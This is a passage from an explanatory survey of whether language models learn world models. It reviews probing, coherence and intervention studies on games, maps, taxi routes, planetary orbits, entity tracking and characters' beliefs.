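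The test that Jin and Rinard call an intervention changes the labels, not the network's activity. So unlike the experiments on Othello and chess, it cannot show that the network uses the robot's state to choose its next operation. The two scores rose together, which makes this plausible, but both might have improved for another reason.

### Grids in the text

The training text included the grids, but in one sense the network still learned from form alone. Each grid was a row of tokens, one per square, and the network received it the same way it received the program. Nobody marked which tokens were inputs and which were outputs, or built in a way to interpret them. This counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could use unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

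But every program in the training text also came with five correct examples of its inputs and outputs, which were deliberately left out of the Java test. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network could learn what programs do from the programs alone. The network still went beyond the examples it was given, because the states in the middle of a run never appeared in the training text.

### From closed worlds to open text

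Othello, chess and Karel are closed worlds. Each has a state of a few dozen squares, fixed rules govern every change, and each move or operation corresponds to one event. The sequence of moves or operations, together with the starting grid in Karel, determines the current state exactly. Much of that state also affects what can come next, so tracking it immediately helps a network predict.

Ordinary text has few of these properties. Writers leave things out, make mistakes, lie and change the subject, and most of what is true in a situation has no effect on the next word. Karvonen's networks come closer to ordinary text because they were trained on games played by people with aims and varying abilities, but he acknowledges that chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language. The experiments on games show that next-token prediction can produce an internal model of an environment and that the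 network may then rely on it. Determining whether this also happens with ordinary text requires evidence from networks trained on it.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a map of the world in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models nearly 40,000 place names, such as "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

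For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe's R² on names left out of its training was 0.91 for the locations of places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. More flexible probes hardly did better. The R² for places in New York was only 0.36, which Gurnee and Tegmark attributed to the obscurity of many of them. Larger models did better on every dataset.

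A high R² does not require a map, because countries differ from one another far more than places within a country do. Suppose three countries have their centres at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and each contains one town 5 degrees north of its centre and one 5 degrees south. If a network encodes only which country a town is in, a probe can learn the three latitudes and predict the centre every time. Its average squared error is 25, while the total variance of the towns' latitudes is about 292, so

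R² = 1 − 25/292 ≈ 0.91

The network in this example has no information about where a town lies within its country, or even where the countries lie. The probe learns the geography from the correct answers used to train it.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this problem and tested for it by leaving out all the places in one country while they trained the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so chance is 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe's training data included no places from the same country. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features, and accept that a hierarchy of regional labels could also explain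 it.

For historical figures, leaving a whole century out of the probe's training data barely raised the error, from 0.115 to 0.119. That looks more like a continuous timeline. But writing about the seventeenth century shares much of its vocabulary with writing about the sixteenth and the eighteenth, so a probe could place seventeenth-century figures between the two from vocabulary alone.

### The objection from co-occurrence

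In 2009, long before Llama 2, the psychologists Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the approximate positions of cities from how often their names occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that such studies covered at most a few hundred famous cities and found fairly weak correlations.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) compares language models with static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Static embeddings are word vectors, like those of word2vec, that stay the same in every context. Probes on these vectors predicted the coordinates of places and the years people died. The language models did better, but where the study could examine their advantage, it came mostly from choosing the right country or century. Their advantage was much smaller in ordering places within a country or people within a century, where a map or a timeline would help most.

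Some of the remaining advantage came from working out who or what a name refers to. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, which already separate people or places with the same name, predicted years of death as well as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did, and coordinates as well as a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B.

These results make a successful probe weaker evidence of a world model. The language models still contain geographical information, as do the static vectors. Nearby places tend to share a language, institutions and neighbours, and writers mention these things. The success of such simple vectors is further evidence that text reveals a lot about the world, but it does not show whether a language model arranges that information as a map and uses it as one.

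Gurnee and Tegmark offer a little evidence that the model uses these features. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a single neuron, one unit of the network, whose activity rose and fell with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a sentence saying that a particular work was written in "19", held the neuron at various values and watched the prediction for the next digits. The predicted decade changed in all three examples, one for each kind of work. This shows that the neuron affects the dates the model predicts, but to show that the model uses a map, an experimenter would need to shift a town's coordinates and find matching changes in several answers, such as which towns are nearby and which direction to travel to reach them. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that these features belong to a larger model used for inference, but say they have not shown it.

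### Keeping track of a changing situation

A model can store the location of the Caspian Sea during training because that location is fixed. A story is harder, because its characters and objects move and the model has to follow them as it reads. Researchers call this entity tracking, and many test it with a task that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. A text lists what several boxes contain and then describes changes, such as "Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4." The model has to predict what is in a given box at the end.

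Earlier work had found robust entity tracking only in large models trained on a lot of computer code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on more natural narratives and found the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Both people and models became less accurate as the situation grew more complicated, and the largest models were more accurate than people. Further training to follow instructions improved the models' performance on explicit questions about the situation, but not on indirect measures of tracking. The ability therefore seems to come from pretraining. These tests measure behaviour, and a model could pass them in more than one way.

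Suppose Box 1 contains an apple, Box 2 a key and Box 3 a glass, and then someone swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 3. A model could answer a question about Box 1 by updating an internal table when the swap happens, so that Box 1 is now paired with the glass. It could also keep the original pairs and, when the question comes, identify the swap with Box 3 and look up what Box 3 contained at the start. Both methods give the right answer, but only the first keeps a current record of what each box contains.

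Two studies from 2026 looked inside language models, and both found something closer to working out an object's state when it is needed than to updating it after every change. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used interventions on a task with swaps. It reports that the models pass information about the swap forward through intermediate tokens and apply it when they retrieve the answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) replaced the models' activity on one text with their activity on another, and examined how their predictions developed from layer to layer. It concludes that models collect the relevant parts of the text when they need the state of a particular box, instead of tracking the whole situation step by step.

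A transformer can work out what it needs from earlier tokens without keeping a running summary of them. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that accurate next-token prediction therefore does not guarantee that a network's final activity at one token is a full belief state.

Teoh and colleagues prove that a network's final activity, h, contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the rest of the text if it meets two conditions. The first is that h gives the correct probabilities for the next token, and the second is that h and that token together determine the next h. Repeating these two steps gives the probability of any continuation. They trained transformers to meet the second condition as well as to predict tokens, and report better results on tests of world modelling and planning than with next-token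 prediction alone.

This may explain why networks track the state of an Othello board but not the contents of boxes in a story. The legal moves in Othello depend on many squares at every turn, whereas a story can go on for pages before the contents of Box 2 affect the next word. When Rofin and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT, probes were less accurate for squares that did not affect the next legal moves. The network learned about these squares mostly through circuit sharing, meaning that it applies the same calculation at every turn, and to a smaller extent because later predictions would need them.

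## Can a system predict well with an incoherent model of the world?

A network that always predicts a legal move may still have lost track of everything that doesn't affect that move. Li and colleagues first checked Othello-GPT, a network that learned Othello from lists of moves, by counting how often its predictions were legal, and others have used the same check for chess. This check is weak because very different situations can allow the same next step.

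### A map with three streets

Suppose a town has four corners and three streets. The first street runs north from A to B, the second east from B to C, and the third south from C to D. A taxi starts at A and can drive either way along each street. A log records only its moves, such as "north, east, south". At A and at D, the taxi can only go north. At B it can go south or east, and at C it can go south or west.

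A predictor can do well here using only the last move. It predicts "north" at the start and after every move south, and "south" after every other move. These predictions are always legal, although the predictor doesn't track whether the taxi is on the west or east side of town. The side matters one move later, because the taxi can go north and then east from A, but going north from D takes it to C, where no street leads east.

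The logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out in the late 1950s how much such continuations reveal. Call two histories s and t equivalent if, for every continuation x,

sx is legal exactly when tx is legal

If there are finitely many groups of equivalent histories, a machine with one state per group can recognise every legal sequence, and no smaller machine can. In the town, there is one group for each corner and one for illegal histories. "North, east, south" and "north, south, north, east, south" both end at D, so they allow the same continuations. If two histories end at different corners, there must be at least one continuation that only one of them allows, though it may be several moves long. Grouping histories this way is the deterministic counterpart of sorting texts by belief state.

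In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that a system which allows exactly the legal next tokens after every history also allows exactly the legal sequences. Perfect next-token prediction would therefore be enough for a coherent model, but a system can be nearly perfect and still have no model at all. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a predictor that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions.

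### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues measured how well trained networks meet the two requirements, using a public record of taxi rides in Manhattan. The record gives only where each ride began and ended, so they worked out the turns on a street map with 4,580 intersections. One training set contained the shortest routes, another contained the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. Each sequence gave the starting point, the destination and then the compass direction of every move. They trained a separate transformer on each set to predict the next token.

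To measure compression, the researchers took two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination, then sampled 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The pair passed only if the network also allowed all 30 after the other route, meaning it gave every token a probability above 0.01. To measure distinction, they compared histories that led to different states. A continuation distinguishes two histories if it is valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network identifies, and precision is the share of the continuations it treats as distinguishing that actually are.

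| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures of 100% are rounded. The networks were also good at finding routes. The first network produced the shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places that were not in its training data. The compression scores are far worse than this success would suggest.

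The compression test is very strict. If each continuation has 50 turns, 30 continuations give a network 1,500 chances to disagree with itself. A network that did so on one turn in 2,000, independently each time, would pass only 47% of the time (0.9995^1,500 ≈ 0.47). The third network's score of 0.50 could therefore come from very rare errors. The same network scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn.

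The two networks trained on short routes could also have low recall without having a faulty map. A legal turn that leads away from the destination hardly ever appears in their training data, so a good predictor should give it a very low probability. The test then treats the network as if it had judged the turn illegal, when it may only have judged it unlikely. Training on random walks largely avoids this problem.

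### Impossible streets and forced detours

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever a route was legal. When a route contained an impossible turn, they added whichever new street made the longest stretch of the remaining route possible. The map for the random-walk network contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

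They also took correct routes, introduced random mistakes at the network's own error rate and drew a map from those. This map looked much more like Manhattan than the one drawn from the network's routes. The result suggests that the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips, but it doesn't show that the network contained the strange map. The drawing procedure turns every error into a street, even if the network has no map.

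People's mental maps are distorted too. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, because California is west of Nevada, although San Diego is further east. A distorted map can still get someone home, so it is more useful to ask what happens when the taxi leaves its intended route.

Vafa and colleagues tested this by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that stayed legal and ended there.

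| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The first network's training data contained only shortest routes, so any detour gave it an unfamiliar history. A street map would have made the detour easy to handle, because the rest of the route depends only on the current intersection and the destination. The network's collapse after detours is the study's clearest evidence that good predictions can depend on something much less general than a map.

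Othello showed the same contrast. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, so by this test it had nearly recovered the game. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal to the end, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games. Strong players avoid most legal positions, so their games give a network few examples of those positions to learn from.

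### What a network assumes when it learns something new

Detours test a network on a slightly altered version of its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead gave networks new tasks with very few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend examples to new cases in some ways rather than others, which reveals what it treats as similar. If a network has learned the state of an environment, it should easily learn other quantities that depend only on that state.

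Vafa and colleagues take their main example from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometrical rules, while Isaac Newton explained them with a law of force that also applied to other problems. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

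They then trained this network a little further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's estimates of the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems, and had a program search for a short formula that fitted the network's answers. From five samples of these answers, the program returned five different formulas, including

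F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". None resembled Newton's law. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied the forces from the most similar cases, led the program to the correct law every time.

A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so predicting the orbit doesn't require the mass, and almost nothing about the mass can be inferred from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by including two known forces from every test system in the training examples. The masses within a system are constant, so the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. In another version, both bodies had similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

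The result is good evidence that the network did not organise what it had learned around Newton's quantities. It is weaker evidence for the study's further claim that the network constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one network's answers, and if no short formula fits those answers, the search will return whichever formula happens to fit each sample best. The comparison method also had an easier task, because it received the state directly instead of having to extract it from a list of positions.

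For Othello, Vafa and colleagues used a more abstract task. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the transformer on 100 labelled games. Two games that reach the same board by different moves should get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for this, and so did a transformer that had never seen Othello before the task. The first transformer was also more likely to give two different boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. In a related test, they trained a network to draw the board. When it drew the wrong board, that board often had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had merged such boards, as the taxi predictor merged A and D.

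But random labels are odd things to learn, since two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two with nothing in common. The original training helped a great deal on more natural questions. The transformer learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. It had evidently kept a lot of reusable information about the board, even if it did not treat the whole board as a single state.

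### Many local rules

Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that work in particular cases. They cite earlier research on Othello-GPT's internal calculations, which found a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general procedure for updating the board.

One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It then pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. The rule applies only to those squares, so other neurons have to handle the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The rule can also be wrong, for instance when the player already owned one of the discs, and later layers then correct the result.

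Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the network's eight layers identified about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Turning off one of these neurons usually had only a small effect on the network's prediction of the corresponding move. The researchers described the finding as interim and could not rule out that the network had also learned a general procedure.

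A collection of local rules can still amount to a world model, because how a network computes a state is a separate question from whether its states are coherent. If the rules together give the right board after every sequence of moves, and the network uses that board to choose its predictions, it meets the definition of a world model used here. Othello-GPT comes close, since the version trained on random games scored almost perfectly on the Myhill–Nerode test.

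The architecture of transformers also suits this method. A person updates the board after each move and starts from the result at the next one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its early layers at one move can't use a board that its later layers computed at the previous move. It has to work out much of the board afresh each time, so combining many partial clues at once may be close to the best method available. But such rules lack generality. A player who knows how discs change colour can immediately play on a 10-by-10 board, whereas a rule about A4 is useless for a row that did not exist during training.

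### The same picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues think that this lack of generality may be common. They propose the "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in several places, and entangled if things that ought to be independent affect one another. They compare such a representation to a messy computer program full of copied code.

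Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of variations. Kumar and colleagues took the same architecture with random settings and trained it in the usual way until it drew an almost identical skull.

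The two networks worked very differently inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing a single setting could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final picture, and changing a setting distorted the skull in meaningless ways. A network can therefore produce a symmetrical picture without using the symmetry, just as the taxi predictor predicted legal turns without using the map.

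The comparison is weaker evidence about training in general. The second network was given the right colour for every point, so it never had to generalise, and nothing in its training favoured treating the two sides as one. Visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing pictures whose variations were interesting, which favours networks that change in orderly ways. Kumar and colleagues describe the link to language models as an analogy and offer one example from GPT-3. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese each time. They infer that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two sums, though a single procedure that certain words disrupt would produce the same errors.

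They also say that these signs may disappear in larger models while the fractures remain. The skull shows that this is possible, but if they do disappear, only research inside the larger models can confirm that the fractures remain.

### Whether small networks are a good guide

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on one kind of sequence. The orbit network was trained only on positions, whereas a large language model is also trained on physics textbooks and has to use the same ideas in many contexts. That variety could favour more general representations, much as random walks did for the taxi networks.

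There is limited evidence from larger models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score, which measures consistency in such cases, was only 0.21.

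In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments in each of five solar systems. They also gave the force at ten of those moments, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other moments were mostly poor. All three had surely encountered Newton's law in their training text, so their difficulty may have been recognising that it applied. The test was small, and the researchers could not run the full version because they could not retrain the models, which have since been overtaken by newer ones.

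### Training for a consistent state

If next-token prediction leaves a network free to treat equivalent histories differently, one way to remove some of that freedom might be multi-token prediction, in which the network learns to predict several tokens ahead. This fits the Myhill–Nerode theorem, because two states may allow the same next tokens and differ only in longer continuations.

Teoh and colleagues instead use next-latent prediction, based on their theorem about when a network's final activity is a full belief state. During training, a small second network takes the transformer's final activity at one token and the next token itself, and predicts the transformer's final activity at that next token. Training on the prediction errors also changes the transformer, so it learns to keep the information needed for the following step. After training, the transformer can run without the second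 network.

They tested the method on the random walks from the taxi study.

| Training objective | Legal next turn | Compression | Legal routes with 75% forced turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Eight tokens ahead | 100% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next latent | 100% | 0.71 | 95% |

The ordinary network did better than the one in the original study, which scored 0.50 for compression and 74% with the same proportion of forced turns. Teoh and colleagues went through the training data six times, while the 2024 study did so once, so some of the incoherence that Vafa and colleagues found may have come from stopping training early. Next-latent prediction improved compression further, and the map drawn from its routes had fewer false streets, most of them local. But predicting eight tokens ahead worked just as well for detours, so the advantage on detours does not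 depend on predicting internal activity.

Next-latent prediction has so far brought a small benefit for ordinary text. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, object that predicting the next internal state is not enough. A world model should be able to run forward for many steps and give the range of possible futures, whereas a network trained to minimise squared error learns only the average next state. Suppose a number changes by the rule

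next = current² + noise

where the noise averages 0 and has a variance of 1. Starting from 0, the best one-step prediction is 0, and applying the same predictor again gives 0² = 0. But after one real step the number is usually not 0, and its square averages 1, so the true average after two steps is 1. The predictor is perfect for one step and wrong for two.

In another of their examples, a point moves around a circle, and an observer sees only how far left or right it is. One observation doesn't show whether the point is on the upper or lower half, so it doesn't show which way the point will move next. When predicting eight steps ahead, a network that saw only the latest observation had an average squared error of 2.27, compared with 0.03 for a network that saw the last eight. Both had trained only on one-step prediction, so the first network did worse because it lacked information about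 the point's state, not because it lacked practice at predicting further ahead.

Wang and colleagues direct their argument at LeNEPA, a method for numerical data such as sensor readings, and do not test the method of Teoh and colleagues. The objection about averages is weaker against that method, because its second network also receives the next token, and chance enters a text through the choice of token. Once that token is known, an ordinary transformer's next activity has only one possible value, and its output step still gives a full set of probabilities for the following token. But the theorem assumes that both predictions are exact, while a trained network makes neither perfectly, and small errors in its state can grow as it runs forward.

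## Can a text predictor model the beliefs and intentions of writers?

What people write depends on their beliefs and aims as well as on the facts, so two people who own the same kettle may write opposite reviews of it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a network trained only on text can model these beliefs and aims in a narrow sense. He claims that current language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text and of the people mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations then affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what she writes.

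Andreas starts from a standard picture of action that he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. From these she forms an intention I, such as to warn a friend, and the intention leads to an utterance. The probability of a text is then

p(text) = Σ p(B, D) p(I | B, D) p(text | I), summed over all B, D and I

The formula for text with a hidden cause also applies when the cause is a writer's state of mind. Bender and Koller stressed that the training data does not contain communicative intents. Andreas agrees, but treats these intents as latent variables that a network may infer because they help it predict text.

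His example is a text whose writer promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so to continue the text well, a model has to estimate what else a person with this belief would say rather than rely on what most people write about vegetables.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia whose articles are lists of simple statements, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of statements and B-type authors believe another. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each type writes a third of the articles, each article has one author, and authors write only what they believe.

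The encyclopedia as a whole has no coherent viewpoint. A network that learned only how often each statement occurs would mix the two sets in nearly every article it wrote. But the statements within an article are related, because they share an author. Suppose that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, and that authors pick statements at random. If an article begins with k statements from set A and none from set B, where k is at least 1, then

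p(author is A-type) = 2^k / (2^k + 1)

An A-type author was certain to pick from set A each time, whereas an O-type author had only a one in two chance.

| Statements so far, all from set A | Probability of an A-type author | Probability that the next statement is from set A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A network that works out the type of author therefore predicts better than one that doesn't, so training favours it.

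Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a recurrent network on them without telling it who wrote what. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the network's activity at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. If each token was one statement and the sets were as described above, 98% is the highest accuracy possible, because one O-type article in 16 begins with five statements from the same set and can't yet be told apart from an A-type or B-type article.

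Andreas also replaced the network's starting activity with the average activity from A-type articles, and 89% of the articles it then wrote were A-type. The rest were O-type, meaning they also included statements from set B.

The experiment shows how a network can learn several coherent viewpoints from contradictory text, but it shows less about belief, because an author's beliefs here are only a list of what she may write. The network would have learned the same thing if the three types of author had been three genres, or if the A-type authors had been consistent liars who believed set B. To distinguish a belief from a habit of writing, researchers need situations where the belief has an effect separate from the habit, such as stories about a character who is wrong about the facts.

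### Reviews, beakers and Professor Smith

Andreas found support for his claims in three earlier experiments on models that are now very old. In one of them, from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron in this network distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. It evidently also controlled the attitude a review expressed, because the network wrote favourable reviews when the researchers held the neuron at its highest value and unfavourable ones when they held it at its lowest. But a reviewer paid to praise a bad product would use the same words as a sincere one, so the neuron doesn't distinguish a sincere attitude from a feigned one.

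In 2021, Andreas, Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye studied beliefs about objects by giving two pretrained models texts from adventure games and descriptions of simple laboratory experiments. Linear probes recovered the properties and relations of objects from the models' activity with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied them. After the researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to make the beaker empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

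Andreas counts these states as beliefs of the person in the text. They might equally be representations of the beaker, because the person in these texts is normally right about it. His reading gets some support from the fact that the probes distinguished facts the text had not yet established from facts that were false, since a player may not know something that is already definite in the game.

The third experiment concerned desires. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions, and found that larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to be accurate. It fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories on other subjects.

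Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so the model must have been able to produce some correct answers that it did not give by default. This is what we would expect if it estimated who was answering. Still, 42% of the answers attributed to Professor Smith were untruthful. A new prompt also changes the model's input, so the experiment does not show which internal states made the difference.

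### False-belief tests

Psychologists have a standard way of separating what someone believes from what is true. In the Sally-Anne test, from 1985, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the marble move. The ability to attribute mental states to others is called theory of mind.

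In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of theory of mind, and suggested that this ability might have emerged in them without anyone intending it. Tomer Ullman soon found that trivial changes to the tests made a model fail. One test involves a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who reads the label and can't see inside will believe it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn.

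This failure suggests that the model had learned how such stories usually go. It does not show that the model failed to represent anyone's beliefs, because a person who skims a familiar puzzle can overlook the same detail. It is also weak evidence about later models. Success on such a test does not by itself show that a model represents beliefs, because the Sally-Anne test and many variations of it appear in training text.

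A better test is to ask about the same belief in several ways. In one story from BigToM, a set of stories from 2023, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) compared several models on three kinds of question about such stories. The table shows the share of scenarios in which a model answered correctly for both versions.

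| Question | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the character believe, given what she saw? | 31% | 53% | 97% |
| What will she do, given what she saw? | 26% | 17% | 79% |
| What does she believe, given what she did? | 16% | 18% | 40% |

Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 did well on the question most like the Sally-Anne test but less well on the others. Inferring a belief from an action is harder because the story no longer says what the character saw, so some drop is expected. When the character had missed the change, GPT-3.5 gave her belief correctly 69% of the time but her next action only 19% of the time. It often identified her false belief but predicted that she would act as if she knew the truth.

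### Belief directions in Mistral

Zhu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. They gave it a story followed by a statement, for example that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained linear probes on the activity of each attention head, one of the parallel parts of a transformer's attention step. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and another whether the main character believed it.

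Probes could tell from many attention heads whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at telling whether the character believed it, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads contained both pieces of information, so a probe could tell a false belief from a true one.

The researchers then shifted the activity of the most informative attention heads in the direction that represented "she believes it, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories where the character had missed the change, but fell from 95% to 85% on stories where she had seen it. The share of scenarios in which it answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect.

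An edit that only discouraged the true answer would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones. This may be most of what happened in DeepSeek-7B, the other model Zhu and colleagues tested. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% for false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% for true ones, but the share of scenarios where it got both right only rose from 37% to 38%. Mistral's gain is better evidence that the direction concerns belief, because a fixed preference for one answer could not have produced it. When they applied the same direction to the questions about actions, Mistral's accuracy for false beliefs rose from 30% to 40%, which suggests that the representation has some use beyond the task where they found it.

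### How Llama looks up a character's belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model works out what a character believes, which finding a direction for belief does not explain. The paper mainly studies a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

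According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in three steps:

1. As it reads, it marks each character, object and drink as first or second in order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the second drink.
2. When it reaches the question about Carla and the cup, it searches for the place where the marks for both are stored, and retrieves "second drink".
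3. In later layers, it uses this mark to find the word "coffee" and copies it to the end of the text, where it produces the answer.

Each retrieval is called a lookback. It resembles how a computer program stores the address of some data and fetches the data only when needed.

To test the account, they gave the model another story where Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They then copied activity from the last token of this story to the last token of the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if those layers already contain the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer for either story. This makes sense if those layers contained the mark for "first drink" and the model then looked up that drink in the story it was reading.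 Few other explanations would predict this mistake, so it is strong evidence for the mechanism.

The researchers then added sentences about who could see whom. If Bob can see Carla, he should know about the coffee. The model seems to create another mark at this sentence and use it later to retrieve information about Carla. The researchers took the model's activity at a sentence that said Bob could see Carla and used it to replace the activity at one that said he could not. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. This worked only in layers 10 to 23, while replacing the activity at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between those layers they had to replace both, as expected if the model was matching the two marks there. They did not determine exactly what information about Carla the model retrieves.

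The model seems to work out what Carla believes when a question requires it, as it does with the contents of boxes, instead of keeping an up-to-date record. Prakash and colleagues analysed only 80 stories, all of which the model already answered correctly, so their results explain its successes but don't show how common they are. In these stories, a character who misses an event usually doesn't know the facts, rather than being mistaken about them, though the researchers report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, where characters hold false beliefs.

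Both studies concern characters, whose beliefs are easier to infer than a writer's because the story states what Noor or Bob could see. Writers seldom mention what they have failed to notice, so a model has to infer their beliefs from what they say and leave out. The encyclopedia and the product reviews are closer to that problem, but they don't show whether the network modelled a belief or only a style.

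### Acting on a false belief

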